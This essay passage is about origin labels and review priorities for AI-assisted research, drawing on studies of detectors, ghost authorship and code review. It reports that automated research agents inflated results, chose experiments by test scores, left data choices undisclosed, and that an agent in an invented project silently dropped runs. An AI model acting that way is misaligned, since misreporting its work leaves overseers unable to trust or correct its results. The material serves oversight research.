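Some researchers have tried to measure undisclosed AI use by looking for signs of it in the text. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. For early 2025, it estimates that about 40 papers showed statistical evidence of AI use for every one that disclosed it. The ratio is approximate because it divides an estimate of how much of the text was AI-generated by the share of papers with a disclosure. The method also can't distinguish AI that polished the English from AI that wrote the content. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) reports that many journals don't require authors to disclose grammar and spelling checks, so some of this undisclosed use may have been within the rules.

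Detectors also make mistakes about individual papers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195, only six of which disclosed AI writing help. However, it had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before chatbots became popular. If it wrongly flags 1% of articles, about 73 of the 195 would be false alarms. It also failed to flag nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI writing help, though the model may have written very little of some of these.

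Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only where the words came from. If a researcher takes a hypothesis from a chatbot and writes it up alone, the detector would label the text human. If a chatbot tidies a paragraph about a hypothesis that the researcher spent years on, the detector might label the text AI-written. An overseer who used these labels to decide which ideas needed extra checking would miss the chatbot's hypothesis and might flag the researcher's.

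Fourie's results suggest that this is a practical problem. Of the economists' disclosures that gave enough detail, about four in five mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis. The detector he used flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and about one in eight of the flagged papers had a disclosure. As he points out, a model that cleans data leaves no trace in an introduction's prose. The deception project's exclusion rule was a line of code, and the researcher could have written every word of the final report without knowing about the rule.

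### Where the comparison with models holds

The company statisticians and the deception project's agent both made decisions about the analysis that could change the result, and readers of the final report would not have known who made them. The work was technical and easy to mistake for routine execution.

A researcher who signs for an agent's work can also end up in the position of a guest author, though this may be true of only part of a project. In the deception project, the researcher wrote the definition of deception and could defend it in detail, but knew no more about the exclusion rule than Lisse would have known about a decision Merck made before contacting him. One signature on the whole report would hide this difference. If the person who accepted a component can't explain it without asking the model, that should be noted in the record.

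Drug companies gain from favourable results, so a reader who discovers a company's hidden role can guess which way the article is likely to lean. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of recommending the experimental drug were about five times higher in trials with for-profit funding, after allowing for how well the drug had worked. An AI model has no such commercial motive, and its mistakes may point in any direction. They may also lean towards whatever its training rewarded, but an overseer would need evidence about the particular model to know whether they do.

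An AI company testing its own product has a commercial motive even if people do all the research, so an origin label of "model" is a poor way to record that motive. A separate entry could list who paid for the work and who would benefit from a favourable result.

Hidden work by a model should also be easier to uncover than ghost authorship. Ethics committee files revealed the statisticians and a lawsuit revealed the list of sertraline manuscripts, whereas a lab can save its agents' logs automatically. But while a drug company knows what its statisticians did, a researcher may leave out a model's decision because they never noticed it, and penalties for dishonest authors wouldn't prevent such omissions.

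The medical evidence doesn't show whether hidden contributors, human or AI, make research less accurate. Gøtzsche and colleagues showed that hidden contributors were common, but they didn't test whether the trials with ghost authors had more errors than the others. The study of for-profit funding looked at who paid for a trial, not at whether it had hidden contributors. Sismondo says that ghostwriting and honorary authorship are not scientific problems in themselves, but become so when they bias the science towards particular interests.

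### Human work behind a model's idea

A record that gives a model too much credit can also hide human contributors. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research proposals and papers on language models and related topics. They told the experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the source. The experts scored each one from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

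Twelve of the documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 after Gupta and Pruthi checked with the earlier work's authors, or 36% if they included cases where they couldn't reach those authors. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to what a 2023 paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of its method matched that paper too. Reviewers in an earlier study had missed the match, but they had been judging whether proposals were new and feasible, not searching for a source.

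The experts may have found more overlap because they expected it, and they didn't examine any human proposals for comparison. Most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the rate may be different now. A close match doesn't prove the model copied, since it could have arrived at the same method independently. An overseer should want to know about the earlier paper in either case.

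Finding the paper an idea came from is harder than confirming the match. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers, then tested whether software could match them to the originals. Two language models each identified the match about 89% of the time when given both versions, but 51% and 69% of the time when they had to search for the original themselves. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 disguised papers it was given. Newer models may search better, but a plagiarism checker's failure to find a match is weak evidence that an idea began with the model.

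Much stronger AI work can have the same problem. OpenAI's model produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematically well-defined theory. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, and that the submission then passed stronger tests they devised. They also say OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. The proof is still correct, and no proof assistant could have detected the missing credit.

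The human work behind the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is better known. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a rival team, which also used AI, both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. If both teams' records listed only "model", a reader might think the teams had arrived at the same approach independently, when both had inherited it from the pair.

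Sometimes nobody can trace an idea that far. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, a member of the rival team, had used OpenAI's models among others. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, he asked OpenAI whether it had used his team's data. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer him about training. He says he is not accusing anyone. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the team's work before its release. It said de-identified data from the team's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later gave *The New York Times* a more strongly worded statement.

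A session log can't show whether a model's idea came from earlier work in its training data, because the log starts long after training ended. Labelling an idea "model" or "human" therefore only records who contributed it during the logged session. A lab could add a field for the closest earlier work, with a note on who searched for it and how. For the few ideas that matter most, it could also write to the people who did that work, as Gupta and Pruthi did. In four cases, those people thought the overlap was much smaller than the expert had, and scored it at least two points lower.

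## Whether records of origin help reviewers find faults

So far, the case for origin labels has rested mainly on the argument that they might help overseers choose what to check. Researchers have begun to collect relevant evidence, though most were studying slightly different questions. Some compared models' work with people's, which bears on whether origin predicts faults. Others gave an auditor detailed logs to see whether it would detect faults that don't show in the finished paper. A third group showed reviewers identical code with different labels and measured the reviewers' reactions.

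Three claims need separate evidence: that logs expose mistakes, that the origin of a piece of work predicts how many faults it has, and that knowing the origin helps reviewers find those faults. Logs could expose a person's mistakes as readily as a model's, and would then be worth keeping even if origin predicted nothing. A model's work could also contain far more faults than a person's while reviewers who know this still fail to find them.

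### Does origin predict faults?

The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, required authors to report how much of the work AI had done. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. An AI agent had to be the main author of every paper, and people could be co-authors. Authors gave a grade from A to D to each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. An A meant that people had done at least 95% of the work, and a B between 50% and 95%. A C meant that AI had done between 50% and 95%, and a D at least 95%.

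The conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models scored each from 1 to 6. A human expert also reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48. Authors reported a D at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more.

The numbers are too small to be sure that leaving everything to AI lowered a paper's chances of acceptance. The percentages correspond to about 7 of 47 accepted papers (they fit 47 better than 48) and 52 of the 206 others. If leaving everything to AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time. The gap also nearly vanishes if the count includes all papers with a C or D at every stage, which made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

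Even a clearer gap wouldn't show that origin predicts faults. Authors estimated their own shares, and those who left everything to an agent may have been less experienced or less careful in other ways. Acceptance also depended on originality and significance, and on three models whose scores differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 4.23, and GPT-5's averaged 2.30. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were unfinished or its results cherry-picked.

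References are a more direct measure. The organisers used software to look up every reference, and it matched all of them in about 44% of submissions. In each of the others, it flagged at least one reference as possibly made up. Bianchi and colleagues don't report whether AI had done more of the work in the flagged papers, which is the comparison an overseer would want.

### Ideas before and after testing

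A randomised experiment provides better evidence, though only about ideas for methods. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each for a new way to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers chose a topic but not an idea, and nobody told them whether a human or the agent had written theirs. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, then each wrote a short paper. Other experts, who also didn't know the ideas' origins, reviewed each paper and its code.

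In an earlier study, experts had rated the same ideas when they were still proposals, so each idea had scores from before and after anyone tried it. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
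| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on every measure after testing. With only 43 ideas, these final differences could easily be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is better established because it was statistically significant on all four measures.

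So the study shows that experts reading proposals overrated the AI's ideas more than the human ones, not that the AI's ideas were worse. In the arithmetic used earlier, this resembles a difference in *m*, the chance that a reviewer misses a fault, more than in *e*, the share of components that have one. The reviewers' comments suggest how it happened. Those who read the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while those who read the finished papers saw weak results, missing comparisons and high costs.

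Si and colleagues also checked whether a switch to automatic scoring could explain their results. Six of the AI ideas called for people to judge a model's outputs, but the researchers had scored these outputs automatically to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

For an overseer, the lesson would be to discount how promising a model's proposal looks until somebody has tested it, and to rely less on the label once results exist. But the ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting. Newer models may not show the same drop, since the best AAR methods in Chen and colleagues' study beat human ideas on test scores. Also, the reviewers rated quality, which is broader than correctness. Their closest measure of correctness was soundness, on which finished projects averaged 5.4 for human ideas and 4.7 for AI ideas. This difference was statistically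 significant, but the test treated several reviews of one project as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

### Where a model's faults occur

Origin may be more useful if it is recorded by component, because models seem to do some kinds of work better than others. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote working code but showed poor research judgment, and graders gave the agents' two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The logs show that both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although they had six days and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures.

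An overseer would have done better to examine these agents' choice of data than their code. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't have the graders assess human papers on the same questions under the same conditions, so the cases don't show that a person's choices would have had fewer faults.

The agents also had AI tools review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. In dozens of rounds, no review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. An entry of "reviewed by AI" would have been accurate for both papers, but badly misleading unless it also included the verdict and the agent's changes in response.

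The origin of code may predict what kinds of faults it has better than how many. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts, leftover debugging lines and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had a more complex structure and more maintainability problems. A reviewer who knew that a model had written a script could use these differences to decide what to look for, although later models may have different faults.

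Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of faults in research designs. The closest study measures how far agents' choices differ from people's. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 152 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the material the human researchers would have had at each stage. They scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the human version the agent's output contained. The agent's best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, its experiment plans 0.36, and its write-ups of given findings 0.65. It tended to build ideas by combining parts of the papers it had read, and it often planned experiments around common models and standard metrics even when the research question called for more specific ones.

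An agent's choice that differs from a person's may be as good or better, so a low score isn't evidence of a fault. But Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that reviewers don't expect because people rarely make them. If they are right, such mistakes are more likely in agents' ideas and experiment plans, which look least like people's, than in their writing.

### What logs add to the finished paper

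The strongest evidence for keeping records comes from an experiment that did not involve origin labels. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training.

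Some of the systems' choices did not appear in the papers they wrote. In one test, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs. It tended to use only part of the data or generate its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

Both systems also tended to pick experiments by their test scores. Researchers are supposed to choose a method using training and validation data and hold back the test data until the end, because otherwise they may select a method that was merely lucky on the test. Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores within sets of five experiments so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.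 For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. A paper that described only the chosen experiment would give readers no sign of the problem.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, a preview version of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four faults of this kind. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half of them faulty. The auditor judged each case once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code. In the table, "found" is the share of faulty cases that the auditor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound cases that it flagged.

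| Fault | Found, paper only | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Only the best results reported | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code.

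The last of the four faults is the closest to the exclusion rule in the invented deception project, where an agent left out four of its 12 runs. The auditor found about a third of the cases of this fault from the paper alone, and two-thirds when it also had the logs and code. The extra material did not reduce its false alarms, perhaps because a long log of discarded runs can look suspicious even when the agent had good reasons to discard them.

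### How many alarms would be right

Half of the cases in this experiment were faulty. In a lab where faults are rarer, more of the auditor's alarms would be false. Let *r* be the share of projects that contain the fault, *t* the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags, and *f* the share of sound projects that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, the auditor with logs and code would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so about 22% of the projects it flagged would be faulty. With the paper alone, it would flag 47 faulty projects and 399 sound ones, so about 11% would be faulty, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking projects at random.

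The auditor would be more useful for clearing projects than for flagging faulty ones. With logs and code, about 3% of the projects it cleared would still be faulty, compared with almost 10% when it saw only the paper. An overseer could reasonably place some trust in a clearance, but would have to investigate a flagged project before concluding that it was faulty.

These figures concern complete logs and code. They don't show that origin labels help, since every case came from an AI system and every label would have been "model". They also don't show what a human reviewer would find, or what a current model would find, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind today's best. Luo and colleagues provided the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much either would have helped alone.

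The test was probably easier than real auditing for two reasons. The auditor received rules for detecting one particular fault, whereas an overseer rarely knows in advance what is wrong. Also, when the systems had produced too few examples of a fault, Luo and colleagues inserted it by hand. For example, to create a case of test data leaking into training, they edited the code and then changed the logs to match. These inserted faults were therefore certain to leave a trace in the logs, but a fault that arises naturally may not leave one.

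### Mistakes in the text and omissions from it

Newer models can find many errors without any logs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well. But the result suggests that the auditor in Luo and colleagues' study did badly with papers partly because it was looking for faults in how the research was done.

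All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Unlike a wrong number, a missing sentence can't be compared with the rest of the text. Leaving the exclusion rule out of the deception project's report was the same kind of omission. Nothing in the report would make a reader doubt its average, but a log of all 12 runs would.

The increase from 71 to 93 also shows that the systems often missed different errors. This is encouraging for a lab that wants a second model to check the first, at least when the errors are in a paper's text.

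Outside reviewers often can't get the logs they would need. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or step-by-step logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A lab that audits its own agents has an easier task if it saved the logs.

### What reviewers do when they see an AI label

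Most software developers report treating AI work with more suspicion than human work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written requests less than human ones, and 61% said they required more evidence for them. If they still had doubts, 19% would block a request with human-written code, while 44% would block one with AI-written code.

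People don't always review the way they say they do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Some reviewers saw a passage with its label and others saw the same passage without it, so any difference in how they read it came from the label.

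Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent about five extra seconds on one six-line passage and 15 on one of 25 lines, an increase of 60%. Many said they had been more thorough, but their eyes moved across the code in steps of the same length, which suggests they read it no more closely. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the reviewers found. The extra time may have helped, because in an earlier study they cite, people who looked at faulty code for longer found more of the faults.

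The label also affected reviewers in opposite ways. Of the 32 reviewers, 12 said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who distrusted AI concentrated on whether the logic was right, while those who trusted it more expected the logic to be sound and looked at style and consistency instead. One test manager said they gave labelled code little attention unless they had time to spare. An overseer therefore can't assume that labelling work as a model's will make every reviewer more careful.

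Each label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers used it. Some treated the prompt as a specification and went back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. They could do this because the label included the prompt as well as the code's origin. In the deception project, putting the researcher's definition of deception next to the scoring script might prompt reviewers to make the same comparison.

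### When the label makes no difference

Familiarity with AI may weaken the effect of a label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. A sentence in each description, assigned at random, said whether the author had used AI. These sentences had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left.

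Earlier experiments found that people think less of those who admit to using AI. Butler and colleagues cite one at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, and the results were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in China. However, some of the engineers may have missed the AI label. In their optional written feedback, they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about code with the label and in 7 of 236 responses about code without it.

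The engineers did react to seniority labels, rating identical code as worse in quality, readability and security when its author appeared to be a junior engineer instead of a principal engineer. Reviewers may likewise go easier on a benchmark if its entry in a contribution record shows that a senior researcher accepted it. Butler and colleagues tested code authors' job titles, not those of people who approve work, but a lab could avoid the risk by hiding names and job titles until a reviewer has finished.

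Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. Butler and colleagues report the number of comments but not how many bugs the engineers found, so their study can't show whether the AI label helped or hindered the engineers in finding them.

### Two studies that measured mistakes

Two experiments tested whether people made better decisions when they knew about AI's part in the code, and their results conflict. The smaller one, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gave 28 people from a university three programming projects with faulty sections written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Half of the participants learned beforehand that Copilot had written these sections. They found and fixed the faults better than the others, who often didn't realise that the code came from AI. The informed group also searched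 more, used Copilot more, and reported a heavier mental workload.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 385 people decided whether to accept a suggested code change. Some suggestions were correct and others were wrong, and each had a label attributing it to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often participants accepted wrong suggestions or rejected correct ones. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when the code was complex.

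The tasks may explain the difference. Tang and colleagues' participants had to find and repair faults in code that always contained some, so extra suspicion could only help. People in the larger experiment made a single decision about a suggestion that might be correct, and suspicion would have caused more mistakes on the correct ones. The participants in 2024 may also have had clearer expectations of how an AI tool would go wrong. Neither study settles the question for research projects, but the larger one is a reason to record how complex a component is as well as who produced it.

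Tang and colleagues included no human-written code for comparison. If reviewers have limited time, a label that leads them to spend more of it on a model's work leaves them less for everything else. In the deception project, a reviewer who spent the whole afternoon on the five components labelled "model" might find a bug in the scoring script but miss that the researcher's definition of deception leaves out misleading truths.

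In everyday work, AI code may get less human review than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. But the rate fell below 30% for the group the paper calls fleet operators, whose work showed the most automation. The data are observational, so the changes may have differed in size or importance. They do suggest that knowing a model wrote something does not ensure that anyone will review it.

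### The experiment nobody has run

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies of which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written code. The candidates include traces of where the code came from, logs of how people validated it and records of the reasons behind it. There is even less evidence about research projects, and no study appears to have given reviewers a flawed project with a contribution record and counted the faults they found. The experiments on labels all used code, usually with one label for a whole passage. None included a choice of benchmark, a definition or a rule for excluding data, where mistakes are hardest to see.

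A test could plant a known fault in each of the six components of a project like the deception project. One group of reviewers would see the project without labels, another would see accurate origin labels, and a third would see the labels and the logs. The researchers would count the false alarms and the faults each group found in the human component and in the model's, and record the time spent.

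A fourth group should receive labels assigned at random. If those reviewers did as well as the ones with accurate labels, the benefit would come from breaking the project into parts and asking people to look at each one. A lab could then get the same benefit from a checklist, without recording where anything came from.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find half of the faults without labels and 60% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 390 opportunities to find a fault. With six faults in the project, that means at least 65 reviewers per group, and probably more because careful reviewers tend to find several faults and careless ones tend to miss several. Tang and colleagues had 14 people in each group.

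## Deciding what people check first

Until somebody runs that experiment, labs have to decide without it how their reviewers should spend their time. A reasonable rule is to rank components by

*p* × *L* × *d* / *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the component contains a fault, *L* is the harm if the fault stands, *d* is the chance that a check would find it, and *c* is the number of hours the check takes. The expected harm from an unchecked component is *pL*. A check removes a share *d* of this, so *pLd* / *c* is the harm it averts per hour.

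People who run drug trials already weigh most of these things. ICH, the international body that writes guidelines for such trials, tells sponsors to evaluate each risk by its likelihood, its impact and how detectable it would be. The guideline doesn't give a formula or include the effort of checking. Detectability also affects the rule in two ways. A fault that earlier checks would probably have missed is more likely to be there still, which raises *p*. The value of *d* concerns only the check the lab might do next, and a check that would probably miss the fault isn't worth much time.

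### Where the estimates come from

The best source for *p* is the lab's own record of faults in similar components. Without one, published studies can suggest where to look. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) analysed reviews of 103 papers written by an automated research system. Papers with lower scores more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and thin statistical validation. But an AI reviewer gave those scores, so the study may overlook the faults such reviewers tend to miss.

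Guesses about *p* can be far off. For *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues studied 11 clinical trials. They expected auditors to find major problems in the records of 5% to 10% of patients, but the auditors found them in 18% to 99%, depending on the trial. Underestimating every *p* by the same factor would not change the ranking, but it would lead the lab to set aside too few hours for checking.

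To estimate *L*, a lab can ask which conclusions would change if the component were wrong. Eigner and colleagues grade mismatches between a claim and what somebody checked, and their grades could serve as a rough scale. A mismatch is critical if the statement has changed or a claim of success would be false. It is major if a quantitative detail differs, a claim remains unchecked, or a report misstates what the checks covered. It is minor if only the form differs and nobody has yet proved the two forms equivalent.

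A lab can measure *d* by planting known faults and counting how many its reviewers find. The result depends heavily on the kind of check, as Luo and colleagues found when they gave their auditor logs and code. *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring* compares methods of checking clinical trial data. A data manager's review could have caught 19 of 53 errors in critical data, while remote monitoring aimed at the main risks could have caught all 53. These figures are upper limits, because a person can overlook an error that the method makes visible.

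Comparing two sets of checks also gives a rough estimate of the share of problems that the first set caught. In Brosteanu and colleagues' study, monitors found problems with patients' consent in 432 cases, and auditors later found them in 76 cases that the monitors had passed. This suggests that the monitors caught about 85% of the cases, though the figure leaves out any that both groups missed.

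Timesheets can be used to measure *c*, and software may reduce it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one part suggests possible errors in a solution and another decides whether they are substantial or imaginary. The system left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review, on average, than methods in which models vote, under the same low limit on wrongly rejecting valid solutions.

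### Ten hours on the deception project

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to check the six components of the invented deception project. The values below are also invented. A harm score of 10 means the main result would be worthless.

| Component | Origin | *p* | *L* | *d* | *c* (hours) | Harm averted | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | Model | 0.20 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
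| Benchmark choice | Model | 0.25 | 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Scoring code | Model | 0.15 | 10 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Definition of deception | Human | 0.10 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Training code | Model | 0.20 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Method idea | Model | 0.30 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The reviewer works down the last column and checks the exclusion rule, the benchmark choice, the scoring code and the definition. This takes eight hours and averts 3.76 of the 6.9 units of harm expected if nobody checked anything. Neither of the other checks fits into the remaining two hours.

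A reviewer who went by *p* alone would check the method idea, the benchmark choice, the training code and the exclusion rule, but not the scoring code. They would use all ten hours and avert only 2.94 units. They would spend three of those hours on the method idea, which has a low *L* because a bad idea would probably show up as a bad score.

Choosing by *L* alone would give the same four components as the full rule. This won't always happen, but a lab that knows little about its fault rates could start with *L*, because it can usually work out which conclusions depend on a component long before it has counted enough faults to estimate *p*.

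The rule doesn't always find the best plan. Checking the training code instead of the definition would fill the ten hours exactly and avert 3.84 units, 0.08 more than the rule's plan. With six components, a spreadsheet can compare all 64 combinations of checks. But the gain here is much smaller than the likely errors in the estimates, and the better-scoring plan would leave out the definition, which determines what every score means.

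The formula also treats each component separately. If the definition and the scoring code are both wrong, the table counts the harm twice, although one fault alone might have ruined the result. The ranking shows which checks to do, but not in what order. The reviewer should probably begin with the definition even though it ranks fourth, because changing it would mean rewriting the scoring code and checking it again.

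Ten hours may also be too few. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) recommends that project plans budget for verification, such as replication and independent code review, as well as for computing and staff. A lab could use the last column to set this budget, adding hours as long as the next check would prevent more harm than the reviewer could prevent by spending the time elsewhere.

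### When the origin label changes the plan

Suppose the reviewer doesn't know who supplied each component and uses 0.20 for every *p*. The scoring code moves ahead of the benchmark choice, but the rule still gives the same four components. The origin labels don't affect which components are picked here, because the differences in harm and checking effort outweigh the differences in fault rates.

Suppose the reviewer assumes that the definition has a 10% chance of being faulty, but the true figure for definitions written by this lab's researchers is 2%. The two hours spent on the definition then avert 0.08 units, and the four checks avert 3.44 in total. A reviewer who knew the true figure would check the training code instead and avert 3.84 in total. The label therefore helps avert another 0.40 units, if the lab has learned from experience how often definitions labeled "human" are faulty.

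The definition and the training code swap places in the ranking when *p* for the definition is 0.06. Learning that a person wrote the definition matters only if it moves the estimate of *p* across 0.06. Even then, a reviewer who had compared all 64 combinations would already have chosen the training code, so would gain nothing from the label.

Origin also affects *d* if reviewers miss more of a model's faults than of a person's, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. If a reviewer who reads the benchmark's questions catches 30% of the faults in a model's choice instead of 60%, the harm averted per hour falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Someone who applied the rule carelessly would then spend less time checking the work that people find hardest to judge.

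The lab can avoid this by ranking possible checks instead of components. Running the training method on a second benchmark might take four hours and expose 80% of the faults. That would avert 0.40 units per hour, so it would be a better use of time than reading the questions.

### Warning signs and clean results

A lab that receives hundreds of results can't estimate four numbers for every component by hand. Eigner and colleagues suggest using the records that their checking software produces to direct people's attention. Their main warning signs would look like this in the deception project:

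- **Split readings.** The software found two meanings of a claim, one of which could be true and the other false. "Deceives the user" might cover only false statements, or misleading truths as well.
- **Disagreeing tools.** Two scoring scripts, each written from the researcher's definition, give different rates of deception.
- **Critical deviations.** The report claims that the method met the lab's condition for success, which covers every completed run, but the script left some of those runs out.

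A person should also look at refuted or inconclusive claims, and at those where a plain-language description of the code only partly matches the original. Claims need less attention if tools that work in different ways have proved them and the descriptions match exactly.

Eigner and colleagues propose this for triage and warn that it guarantees nothing. If every tool processes a claim incorrectly in the same way, the result looks correct, and only someone who knows what the claim meant will notice the error. For example, two scripts that both leave out true but misleading statements could both show deception falling from 30% to 18%, and no warning would appear.

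A clean result should therefore lower *p* without reducing it to zero. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of faulty definitions and 15% of sound ones. If 10% of definitions are faulty, the formula used earlier for the auditor's alarms gives a 31% chance of a fault when the sign appears and about a 5% chance when it doesn't. That is just low enough to rank the definition below the training code, even though a misreading shared by all the tools would have produced the same clean result.

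Labs also have to decide how many warnings justify a check. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring*, derive thresholds for clinical trials from past data and expert judgement. Suppose faulty projects produce *a* warnings on average, sound ones produce *b*, and sound projects are *k* times as common. If the warnings occur independently, the threshold that leads to the fewest wrong decisions is

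(*a* − *b* + ln *k*) / ln(*a* / *b*).

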